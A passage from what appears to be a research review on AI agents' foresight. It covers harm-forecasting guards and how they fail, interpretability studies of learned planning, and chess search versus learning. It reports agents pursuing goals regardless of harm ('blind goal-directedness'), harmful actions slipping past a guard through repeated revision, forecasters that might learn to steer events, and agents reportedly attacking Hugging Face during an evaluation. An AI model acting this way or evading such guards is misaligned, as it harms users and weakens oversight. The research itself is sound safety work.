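The blocking guard improved rule-following in office work for all four agents, but GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed less of their work. In household tasks, only Gemini's safe success improved. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In the paper's separate tests with other forecasters, Qwen scored 77.4 and 78.8 for rule-following with no forecaster, so a change of two points could be chance.

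An optional forecaster helped little. Agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of office runs and at most 16% of household runs, and GPT-5.6-Terra never used it in household runs. After consulting it in office runs, agents usually changed their next action, but the change made an unsafe action safe at most 20% of the time.

Agents with the blocking guard also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) per office task and 3.2 times as many per household task. Chen and colleagues had reported an increase of about 1.9 times for SafePred.

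Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs. The models had to predict whether the current action, or a particular later one, would be risky, looking as far as the sixth action in office work and the third in household tasks. Several models missed many more risky actions after the first step, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can hide these misses because most actions are harmless. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, a forecaster that never gives a warning is 95% accurate.

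The decline varied by model. Qwen-AgentWorld, which its developers trained to simulate agents' environments, stayed relatively good at spotting later risks when it predicted them in one jump. The test is also stricter than a guard needs, since a warning that the fifth action will be risky counts as wrong if the harm comes at the fourth. But six actions is still a short horizon compared with the 200 steps before the auditor arrives.

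In another experiment, the researchers damaged the forecasts before the agent saw them. With Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text but kept the guard's original verdict on whether the action was risky. The rule-following score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. This suggests that Qwen could avoid violations without the explanation but needed it to find another way of doing the task.

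Reversing the verdict as well, so that risky actions looked safe and safe ones looked risky, gave Qwen a rule-following score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. Gemini scored 100 and 4.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so we can't learn much about a guard from its safety score unless we also know how much work the agent completed. JANUS's safety result on LPS-Bench is hard to interpret for this reason, because its completion rate is missing.

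The researchers also replaced the forecast with the real result of trying the action in a copy of the environment. Gemini's rule-following score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's scores hardly changed. Even a perfect prediction of one action's result can miss harm that depends on later actions.

A correct warning can fail to prevent an unsafe action. In one household simulation, a forecaster blocked an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off first, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The guard let the agent pour, and the safety check failed.

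### How far the results conflict

The results differ most clearly on task completion. Chen and colleagues found that SafePred helped the agent complete more tasks, while Zhao and colleagues found that a similar guard usually left completion unchanged or reduced it. The choice of models may explain much of this difference. SafePred's forecasts came from Qwen3-Max, while the agent ran on the older GPT-4o, which completed only 22% of its tasks alone. The agent may have improved partly because it got advice from a better model. Zhao and colleagues' agents were newer, completed most of their office work without help and mostly got forecasts from the same model they ran on. SafePred also has the agent revise its whole plan after a warning, whereas the blocked agents in the later study revised the proposed action.

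Zhao and colleagues didn't test JANUS, so their results don't show that a guard trained to forecast would fail in the same way. But the JANUS experiments support part of Zhao and colleagues' argument. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded forecasts only for matching what happened, attack success on LPS-Bench was 0.195, only slightly lower than the 0.211 without forecasting. Forecasts helped most when training also rewarded them for being useful to the judgment.

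The studies are consistent with the view that a guard that can block actions can reduce violations in computer work, and that an untrained forecaster is unreliable more than a step or two ahead. Most of the evidence for long-range forecasting comes from JANUS. A convincing test would run the JANUS guard on HarnessAudit, report completed work as well as violations, and include harms that appear hundreds of steps after the action that causes them.

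Letting an agent revise blocked actions also creates more chances for a harmful one to get past the forecaster, even if the agent isn't trying to fool it. Suppose a forecaster misses 10% of harmful actions, independently each time. If the agent proposes five harmful variants of the same plan, the chance that at least one gets through is 41%.

### Forecasters with no goals of their own

A guard that runs on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots and any harmful goals it has. Some researchers therefore want a system that only answers questions and has no goals in the world to do the forecasting. The agent could then care only about near-term outcomes, which some of them prefer because an agent that cares about distant outcomes has more reason to seek power.

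The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an early version in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012). His system would simulate a proposed AI design and let its designers explore the results before they built it. The simulation would show the future that the AI expects to bring about in pursuit of its goals, so people could look for dangers in it even if it didn't predict the real future accurately. Hibbard also argued that a system could learn the model behind such a simulation without taking harmful actions. His design leaves the final judgment to people, who might notice a harm that no written rule covers, but could easily miss one in a large simulation.

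Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want a mathematical guarantee instead. Their framework has three parts: a world model, a precise specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification. In a probabilistic version, the verifier would have to show that

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{AI's behaviour, world model}) \le \varepsilon$$

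where $\varepsilon$ is the largest risk that people are willing to accept. ProbGuard is a small example of the same idea. Its table of probabilities is the world model, "never reach an unsafe situation" is the specification, and a standard program for checking probabilistic models is the verifier.

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on the approach through a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. The verifier is probably now the easiest part to imagine, because AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. The world model and the specification are harder. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to a model of the world, not the world itself, and that nobody has models or data detailed enough for strong guarantees about most real threats. The reply is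 that a guarantee with stated assumptions is still better than none, because people can examine the assumptions. That seems right for a server with a few well-understood programs, but much less convincing for an agent that deals with the public. ProbGuard's tests used much less data than its guarantee required, even on narrow driving and household tasks.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a less formal approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories that explain the available data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. As a guard, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action leads to harm and block the action if the chance is too high. It would consider many theories instead of relying on the most likely one:

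$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action, data}) = \sum_T P(T \mid \text{data}) \, P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, T)$$

Here $T$ stands for a theory of how the world works. If the server agent's five models are equally credible theories, the chance of an audit is 0.144. A guard that blocks actions with a risk above 0.2 would allow the deletion, even though the risk is 0.6 under one theory. Bengio and colleagues studied a more cautious rule in an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which searches for a plausible theory under which the action is risky. That rule could block the deletion, depending on how plausible a theory has to be.

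In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the Scientist AI. Nobody seems to have published a test of a complete version guarding a capable agent, so there is nothing yet to compare with the JANUS results.

One objection is that leaving goals out of a design doesn't guarantee that the trained system has none. A large network might learn to predict well by some process that also pursues an aim, and researchers can't yet reliably check for this. Another objection is that a forecaster that can block an agent's actions affects the world. If its training rewards it for what happens after its forecasts, it could learn to choose forecasts that steer events. Supporters answer that it should be rewarded only for accuracy, and only on questions whose answers its forecast can't change. But the JANUS guard worked far better when half of the reward for a forecast depended on how useful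 it was in helping the model choose the right label on recorded runs. Because the runs were already recorded, this reward gave the forecaster no reason to influence real events. Training a guard on the results of its interventions would remove that protection.

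## Look-ahead that arises from training alone

The planners and guards described so far all have a forecasting step that somebody designed. Even without one, a network trained only to choose good actions may learn to work out internally where an action leads, and researchers have developed ways to check whether it does.

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. To find out whether the activations contain information about a future event, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the event from them. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it. So researchers also change the activations and check whether the network's choice changes as they expected.

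### A chess network without its search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network passes a position through its 15 layers once and gives a probability for every legal move. It still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

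To find positions that are hard to solve by pattern recognition, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, dropped those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept about 22,500 that the full network solved. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then wins by moving a rook to h4. If the network picked the knight move by pattern alone, h4 shouldn't matter much more than most other squares.

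Leela has separate activations for each square, which makes this testable. The researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that Leela's answer changed a lot but the weaker network's changed little. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing one square's activations with those from the altered version. Replacing the activations of the square where the player's following move would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect in one of the later layers large enough to cut the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

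They also found a component that often carries information from the square where the later move lands to the square where the immediate move lands. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, sharply cut the odds of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

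This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, but only in hard positions that it solves. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's first move. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that Leela considers more than one sequence of moves and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions.

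Leela's look-ahead depends partly on engineered search. Although nobody built a planner into the network, it learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier network had run.

### A box-pushing agent that plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with no built-in planner or explicit world model. The agent learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by trial and error over 250 million steps.

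The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Drawn as arrows on a map, these predictions usually traced routes from boxes to targets. The agent built up these routes gradually, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the maps predicted its later actions more accurately.

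To test whether the agent was using these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the agent's activations to represent the long route, which it would normally avoid. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1%. The box result was much weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5% for random changes.

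The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time around when its plans became readable during training. Together with the interventions, this is convincing evidence that it plans. But it acts on a fully visible eight-by-eight board with four boxes, and Bush and colleagues do not settle whether an ordinary agent could learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

In both games, training favours networks that look ahead, because a missed checkmate can lose the game and a stuck box loses the level. If the server agent's training rewarded it only for free disk space, it would have no comparable incentive to anticipate an auditor.

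### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could write a line of verse without planning how the line will end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

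To see how the model did this, the researchers built a more readable approximation of it, whose parts, called features, often correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing both and adding a feature for "green" there made the model more likely to end the second line with "green", but the same change at other tokens had no effect.

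The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The approximation is also imperfect, and they estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A model could also choose its rhyme early and then write the rest of the line without preparing for it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore require that the model represent a later word in a way that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and that this representation also shape the words leading up to it (backward planning). In their simplest test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", it must already have selected "accountant".

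Of five Qwen-3 models tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. Suppressing the features for the planned word made the right article less likely in these cases. Strengthening them made "an" more likely even in smaller models that had got it wrong.

In rhyming couplets, the same family showed much less planning. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But they found no strong evidence of backward planning, because the lines the models then wrote led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did.

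In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and regard hidden planning as universal in models of this kind. When they steered one model towards a rhyme with "light", its line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also removed the first line and the final word from couplets, then had each model finish the second line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

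*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) suggests a reason for some of the disagreement. Ma and Rui studied models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But replacing the activations there redirected the rhyme in only one of them, Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the time. The others relied throughout on the last word of the first line.

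Maar and colleagues tried their changes at both of these positions and kept whichever position worked better, so some of their successes may come from a model looking back at the word it has to rhyme with rather than from a plan. Looking back wouldn't easily explain why earlier words in the line also changed. The above-chance completions are weaker evidence of planning, because a line about darkness may well end in "night" even without a plan.

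These results all cover very short distances. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, their probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that training on existing text does little to encourage planning, since the correct next word is always supplied even after a bad choice. Training models on the results of their own output may encourage it more.

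These studies also cover only planning inside the activations. Many current agents write out their reasoning before acting, so they can work through distant consequences in text without any hidden plan. The open models in these studies are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

### What competence at long goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result about every agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals, rather than examining one network. They are responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that an intelligent agent doesn't need another.

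In their theorem, a goal is a chain of up to $n$ sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, or a choice between such chains. The agent has a maximum failure rate $\delta$, measured against the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability $q$, this one must achieve it with probability at least $(1-\delta)q$. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. If $n$ is greater than 1, anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

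$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, we infer a probability from the agent's choices, without the agent stating it. Suppose a backup command works with an unknown probability. We ask the agent to have the command work either at most $k$ times in a series of attempts or more than $k$ times. A competent agent will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. We then raise $k$ until the agent switches goals. If it switches when $k$ is about 70 out of 100 attempts, the command probably works about 70% of the time.

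With a failure rate of 10%, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Longest chain of sub-goals | If the true probability is 0.5 | If it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The model becomes more accurate as the agent masters longer chains, but it can still omit rare events. If an audit has a probability of 0.02, an agent competent at chains of 100 could treat the audit as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, doesn't have to learn about unlikely results.

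The result provably fails for a myopic agent, which only pursues goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. Even if the agent pursues these goals perfectly, its choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities, because they show which action is best for the immediate goal but not how likely that action is to work. A myopic agent might still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to perform well.

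The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that its rules never change, and that the agent can see all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the last assumption. The theorem also assumes that every situation can be reached from every other, which is a more serious limit for delayed harm. Deleting logs that nobody can recover breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, where foresight is most needed.

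The theorem also requires the agent to be competent at goals that involve the event in question. If the agent is good only at freeing disk space, the theorem doesn't imply that it has learned anything about audits. The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to simulate the future. The competence conditions may be stricter than necessary in practice, since Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from test agents that fell well short of meeting them.

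### Longer tasks don't require longer predictions

Agents can now complete much longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an agent completes 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR reported time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 from March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 from August 2025. It found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

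METR's latest reliable measurement is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In May, METR reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview but warned that its current tasks can't measure reliably above 16 hours.

An agent can have a 12-hour time horizon without predicting events 12 hours ahead. It can finish a long programming task by writing some code, running the tests and fixing whatever fails, never looking more than a few steps ahead. This works because, unlike the loss of the logs, the mistakes show up quickly and the agent can undo them.

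The survey *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) similarly distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from METR's measure, which uses human working time. It also stresses the software around a model, which runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps. Better software can let the same model complete longer tasks without improving its predictions. The survey treats METR's growth rate as a real measurement but notes that people dispute how well it applies to messier work.

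### Whether this competence extends to side effects

An agent that completes longer tasks has more opportunities to cause side effects, so it matters whether its attention to consequences has also improved. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani et al., 2025) tests something close to this. It defines "blind goal-directedness" as pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

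One study tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4 from May 2025 and GPT-5 from August 2025, on 90 tasks that involved operating an ordinary desktop computer. Some tasks were harmful in ways the agent had to notice from context, some were ambiguous, and others had contradictory or impossible goals. Language models judged the results and agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time. On average, the agents showed blind goal-directedness, pursuing the goal despite such problems, in 80.8% of tasks. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the rate but left a substantial risk.

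The 80.8% figure comes from tasks designed to provoke this behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of how often the behaviour happens in normal use. These models are also more than a year old. Still, GPT-5 had a time horizon of over three hours, so competence at fairly long tasks evidently didn't prevent the problem.

Results were similar on *LPS-Bench* (2026), the benchmark of delayed risks on which Xiong and colleagues tested JANUS. It includes both ordinary users and users who try to misuse the agent. When the researchers ran their agent without a guard, using an open model from April 2025, 84.2% of runs on LPS-Bench ended in harm, compared with 16.6% to 29.3% on their three other benchmarks.

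The benchmarks differ in many ways, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Some of the harm on LPS-Bench also comes from obeying a malicious user, which an agent can do even when it predicts the result correctly. But even a guard without JANUS's training prevented most of the harm. Unless it did so mainly by blocking useful work, it must have been able to recognise many of the risks when asked to look for them.

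In an August 2026 report, METR described how OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation the month before.

### Failing to foresee a harm, or giving it no weight

Harmful behaviour by itself often can't show whether an agent failed to predict the harm or predicted it and didn't care. Take the server agent without discounting, and let $w$ be the weight it gives to the 100-point loss, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight. If it thinks an audit has probability $p$, it values deletion at

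$$10 - 100\,p\,w$$

An agent that gives the loss full weight but puts the chance of an audit at 0.001 values deleting the logs at 9.9. An agent that puts the chance at 0.5 but gives the loss a weight of only 0.002 arrives at the same value. Both delete the logs, but better prediction could help only the first agent, because the second deletes them due to the low weight it gives the loss.

When an agent's beliefs and goals are both unknown, many combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because their method for recovering an agent's world model from its choices relies on knowing which goal it is pursuing each time. Other methods infer an agent's goals from its choices, but they require knowledge of what the agent believes.

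A tester can narrow down the possibilities by telling the server agent that an audit is certain. If the agent still deletes the logs, it gives the loss too little weight. If it compresses them instead, it had either underestimated the chance of an audit or not considered one. Asking another copy of the model how likely an audit is, without mentioning the deletion, may help separate these two explanations.

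The agent's written reasoning can give further clues. Shayegani and colleagues saw some agents work out how to do a task without considering whether they should, which looks like a failure to raise the question. Others justified an action by saying the user had asked for it, or reasoned one way and then acted in another. These agents may have recognised the problem but given it too little weight. However, written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused an action. Maar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations that rationalised it.

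A later study of Leela shows that looking inside the network can sometimes settle the matter. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the right move at an earlier layer but its final output was wrong. Judging from the moves alone, Leela would seem not to have looked far enough ahead.

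But when the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these positions, the look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles. The later layers had shifted towards safer play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. When the researchers counteracted this preference inside the network, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

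Leela also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network had chosen.

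## Explicit simulation compared with learned foresight

Leela can play with or without search, so researchers can measure how much explicit search adds to a network that already looks ahead. Board games suit this comparison because two programs can play each other hundreds of times under the same rules.

### Playing strength with and without search

Researchers usually measure playing strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

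$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of about 0.76. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so a Go rating can't be compared with a chess rating, or an online rating with a tournament one.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go purely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 for its network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability. By the Elo formula, the network would win about one in 211,000 games against the full program. That figure is too extreme to check, but the network would practically always lose.

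Two years of better training had almost made up for the lack of search. The network alone rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison in chess. They also trained a network of their own, with 270 million parameters, to imitate Stockfish, an engine that relies on search. Stockfish 16 rated 15.3 billion moves for them, spending a twentieth of a second on each, which would take a single processor about 24 years. These are the ratings from their tournament, where AlphaZero and Leela searched with 400 simulations per move:

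| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Network trained to imitate Stockfish | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | – | 2,711 |

Search added 440 to 480 points to AlphaZero and Leela, and the imitator finished 412 points below its teacher.

The imitator is better known for its blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2,299. They suggest the gap may arise because people resign lost games while programs play on, because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two pools of players may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master". They think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence because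 online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

The 2,895 rating also relied on some search. Although the network rated positions well, it couldn't tell a win in three moves from a win in five, so in winning positions it sometimes switched between plans and risked a draw. To prevent this, the program used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves when all five were rated more than 99% certain to win.

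Chess puzzles understate the benefit of search. The imitator solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, although AlphaZero was 171 Elo points stronger in the tournament. Miłosz and colleagues found an even larger gap between puzzle skill and playing strength when they trained a network on puzzles alone. The network made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points in actual play.

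### Exchanging training for search

A designer with a fixed amount of computation can divide it between training and search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to measure how much one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed search computation to be cut by a factor of about 15 at the same playing strength, until the search covered only a single position.

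Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the agent acts. Let $C$ be the computation used for the original training and $s$ the computation used for search in each decision. Ten times the training adds $9C$ and saves $\tfrac{14}{15}s$ per decision, so it pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{9C}{\tfrac{14}{15}s} \approx 9.6\,\frac{C}{s}$$

decisions. If training originally took as much computation as a million searched decisions, the break-even point is about 9.6 million. A company that runs the server agent on thousands of machines might get there, but a government using an agent to plan one law wouldn't. Jones gives a related explanation for the exchange rate. Search has to improve only the decision at hand, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

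The rate comes from one small game in which perfect play is attainable, and it may not hold elsewhere. More training can also bring little improvement. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program whose progress had nearly levelled off, in a similar way at 64 and 400 searches per move. Further training seemed likely to add only tens of Elo points, while the program was about 400 points below the strongest Stockfish 13 setting used for comparison.

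The strongest chess programs use both search and learned judgement. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026, both with search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network built to play well without search. When Leela's developers put this network inside the engine's search, its better learned judgement made the search more effective and the full engine stronger. Leela then finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite tournaments.

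### When the situation or the rules change

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network after removing from its training data every position that could arise only when a pawn turns into another piece, such as a board with three white queens. The network chose Stockfish's top move 70.5% of the time on ordinary puzzles and still did so 67.7% of the time on puzzles with the removed kinds of position.

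The network did much worse on stranger boards, where it followed the rules better than it adapted its strategy. With up to 15 white knights on the board, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice and 13.8% were among Stockfish's top ten. It was also weaker than programs with explicit search at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position.

Explicit search still works when the pieces are shuffled, because the rules it simulates still hold, but it works poorly when the goal changes and nobody updates the program. In Horde, another variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish plays for checkmate and can't play Horde, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version that programmers had already extended to support it.

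A shared server is more like Horde than Chess960, since nobody has written down all its rules. There is also no equivalent of Stockfish to label billions of file deletions with their long-term value. Chess moves don't cause harm outside the game, so these ratings measure only how well a program pursues one known goal in a fully known world. They don't show whether either approach would foresee an action that achieves its goal but also leads to a fine after an audit.

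Kumar and colleagues argue that a world model should help most in new situations, because the agent can use it to reason about them as they arise. That seems plausible if the model remains accurate in those situations, but they can be as far outside a learned world model's training data as they are outside the policy's. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that planning alone was not enough for strong generalization.

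### Search as a source of training data

AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 without search, but it had learned from search. DeepMind (2017) described the program as "its own teacher", and its training repeated four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and gives each possible move $a$ a probability $p_a$. It also gives an estimate $v$ of who will win.
2. A tree search uses these numbers to decide which moves to examine. The share of visits each move receives becomes an improved probability, $\pi_a$.
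3. The program picks its moves using the improved probabilities, finishes the game against itself and records the result, $z$.
4. Training adjusts the network so that $p_a$ moves towards $\pi_a$ and $v$ moves towards $z$. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

The quantity that training tries to minimise is

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

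where the last term keeps the network's parameters, $\theta$, from growing too large.

The same method could train the server agent. Suppose its policy gives deletion a probability of 80% and compression 20%, but a search that reaches the auditor spends 70 of its 100 passes on compression. Training then pushes the policy towards 70% for compression. After enough rounds, the agent compresses the logs without running a simulation first. If the search never reaches the auditor, training reinforces deletion just as strongly, and there are no rollouts for anyone to inspect at decision time.

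*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* found that planning helped most during learning, by supplying better targets and data. The usual choice between search and learning therefore seems somewhat artificial, since designers can run a compute-heavy search during training and deploy only the policy it produced.

A policy that imitates a search doesn't fully replace the search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the search's preferences are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search. A sacrifice, for example, may be good only for a player who will find the follow-up. Without search, the network also gets into different positions from those in the games it learned from.

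To correct for this, they further trained a released Leela network on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its puzzle accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9% and its accuracy on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Most of the winning moves that the network newly chose were ones it had already ranked second or third, and it had given none of them a probability below about 5%. If early training made a server agent very unlikely to ask about audits, later practice might likewise never bring that option back.

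### Agents that learn to simulate in words

An agent can also learn to write out a simulation as part of its reasoning, so it needs no separate simulator when it acts. *Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to do this in two stages. The name refers to Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1991 method, which trains a policy on both real experience and experience generated by a world model.

In the first stage, a program tries out many courses of action in the real test environment and a model scores them. A language model turns the search tree into a short piece of reasoning that describes what each option leads to and which one to take. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then learns to write this kind of reasoning without running the search.

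The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In some rounds, the agent carries out its plan, sees what happens and rewrites its reasoning to match. Training then rewards it for producing the corrected reasoning without seeing the outcome first.

The table gives success rates on Sokoban and on ALFWorld's household tasks. The unfamiliar Sokoban levels had larger rooms.

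| Training of the 7B model | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, unfamiliar | Household, familiar | Household, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | – | 35.4% | – |
| Copying DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 72.5% | 57.0% | 59.4% | 54.2% |
| Copying the search summaries | 71.9% | 55.5% | 78.9% | 69.3% |
| Summaries, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 67.8% | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| Summaries, then Dyna-Mind's second stage | 82.5% | 70.1% | 92.5% | 89.1% |

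Training an agent to copy the summaries worked far better on the household tasks than training it to copy DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting agent wrote less than a tenth as much text per turn. Dyna-Mind's second stage then added about four points over ordinary reinforcement learning, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar tasks. It also added four points on AndroidWorld, a test of using phone apps, where the agent completed 40.7% of tasks of familiar types but only 22.9% of new types.

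Yu and colleagues conclude that simulation is central to this kind of task, but their measurements only partly support this. They had a language model score how well the agents' imagined outcomes matched the real ones, from 0 to 1. On the household tasks, the agent that copied DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.34, and the agent that copied the summaries scored 0.37. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score to 0.38, and Dyna-Mind's second stage raised it to 0.43. Meanwhile, success on familiar tasks rose from 59.4% to 92.5%, so most of the improvement came with very little gain in predictive accuracy.

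Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, address a different weakness. They found that a model trained late on examples of look-ahead can learn to write convincing forecasts without learning to predict, which they call the "format-capability gap". Their solution is to start earlier:

1. During a long middle phase of training, they insert forecasts into 200 billion tokens of recorded agent runs. Each forecast summarises what happened later in the run and estimates the chance of success.
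2. They fine-tune the model to write its forecast in a fixed format before each action.
3. In reinforcement learning, a forecast earns reward if its keywords turn up later in the run and if its stated confidence is accurate.

The reward for confidence $q$ is

$$I - (q - I)^2$$

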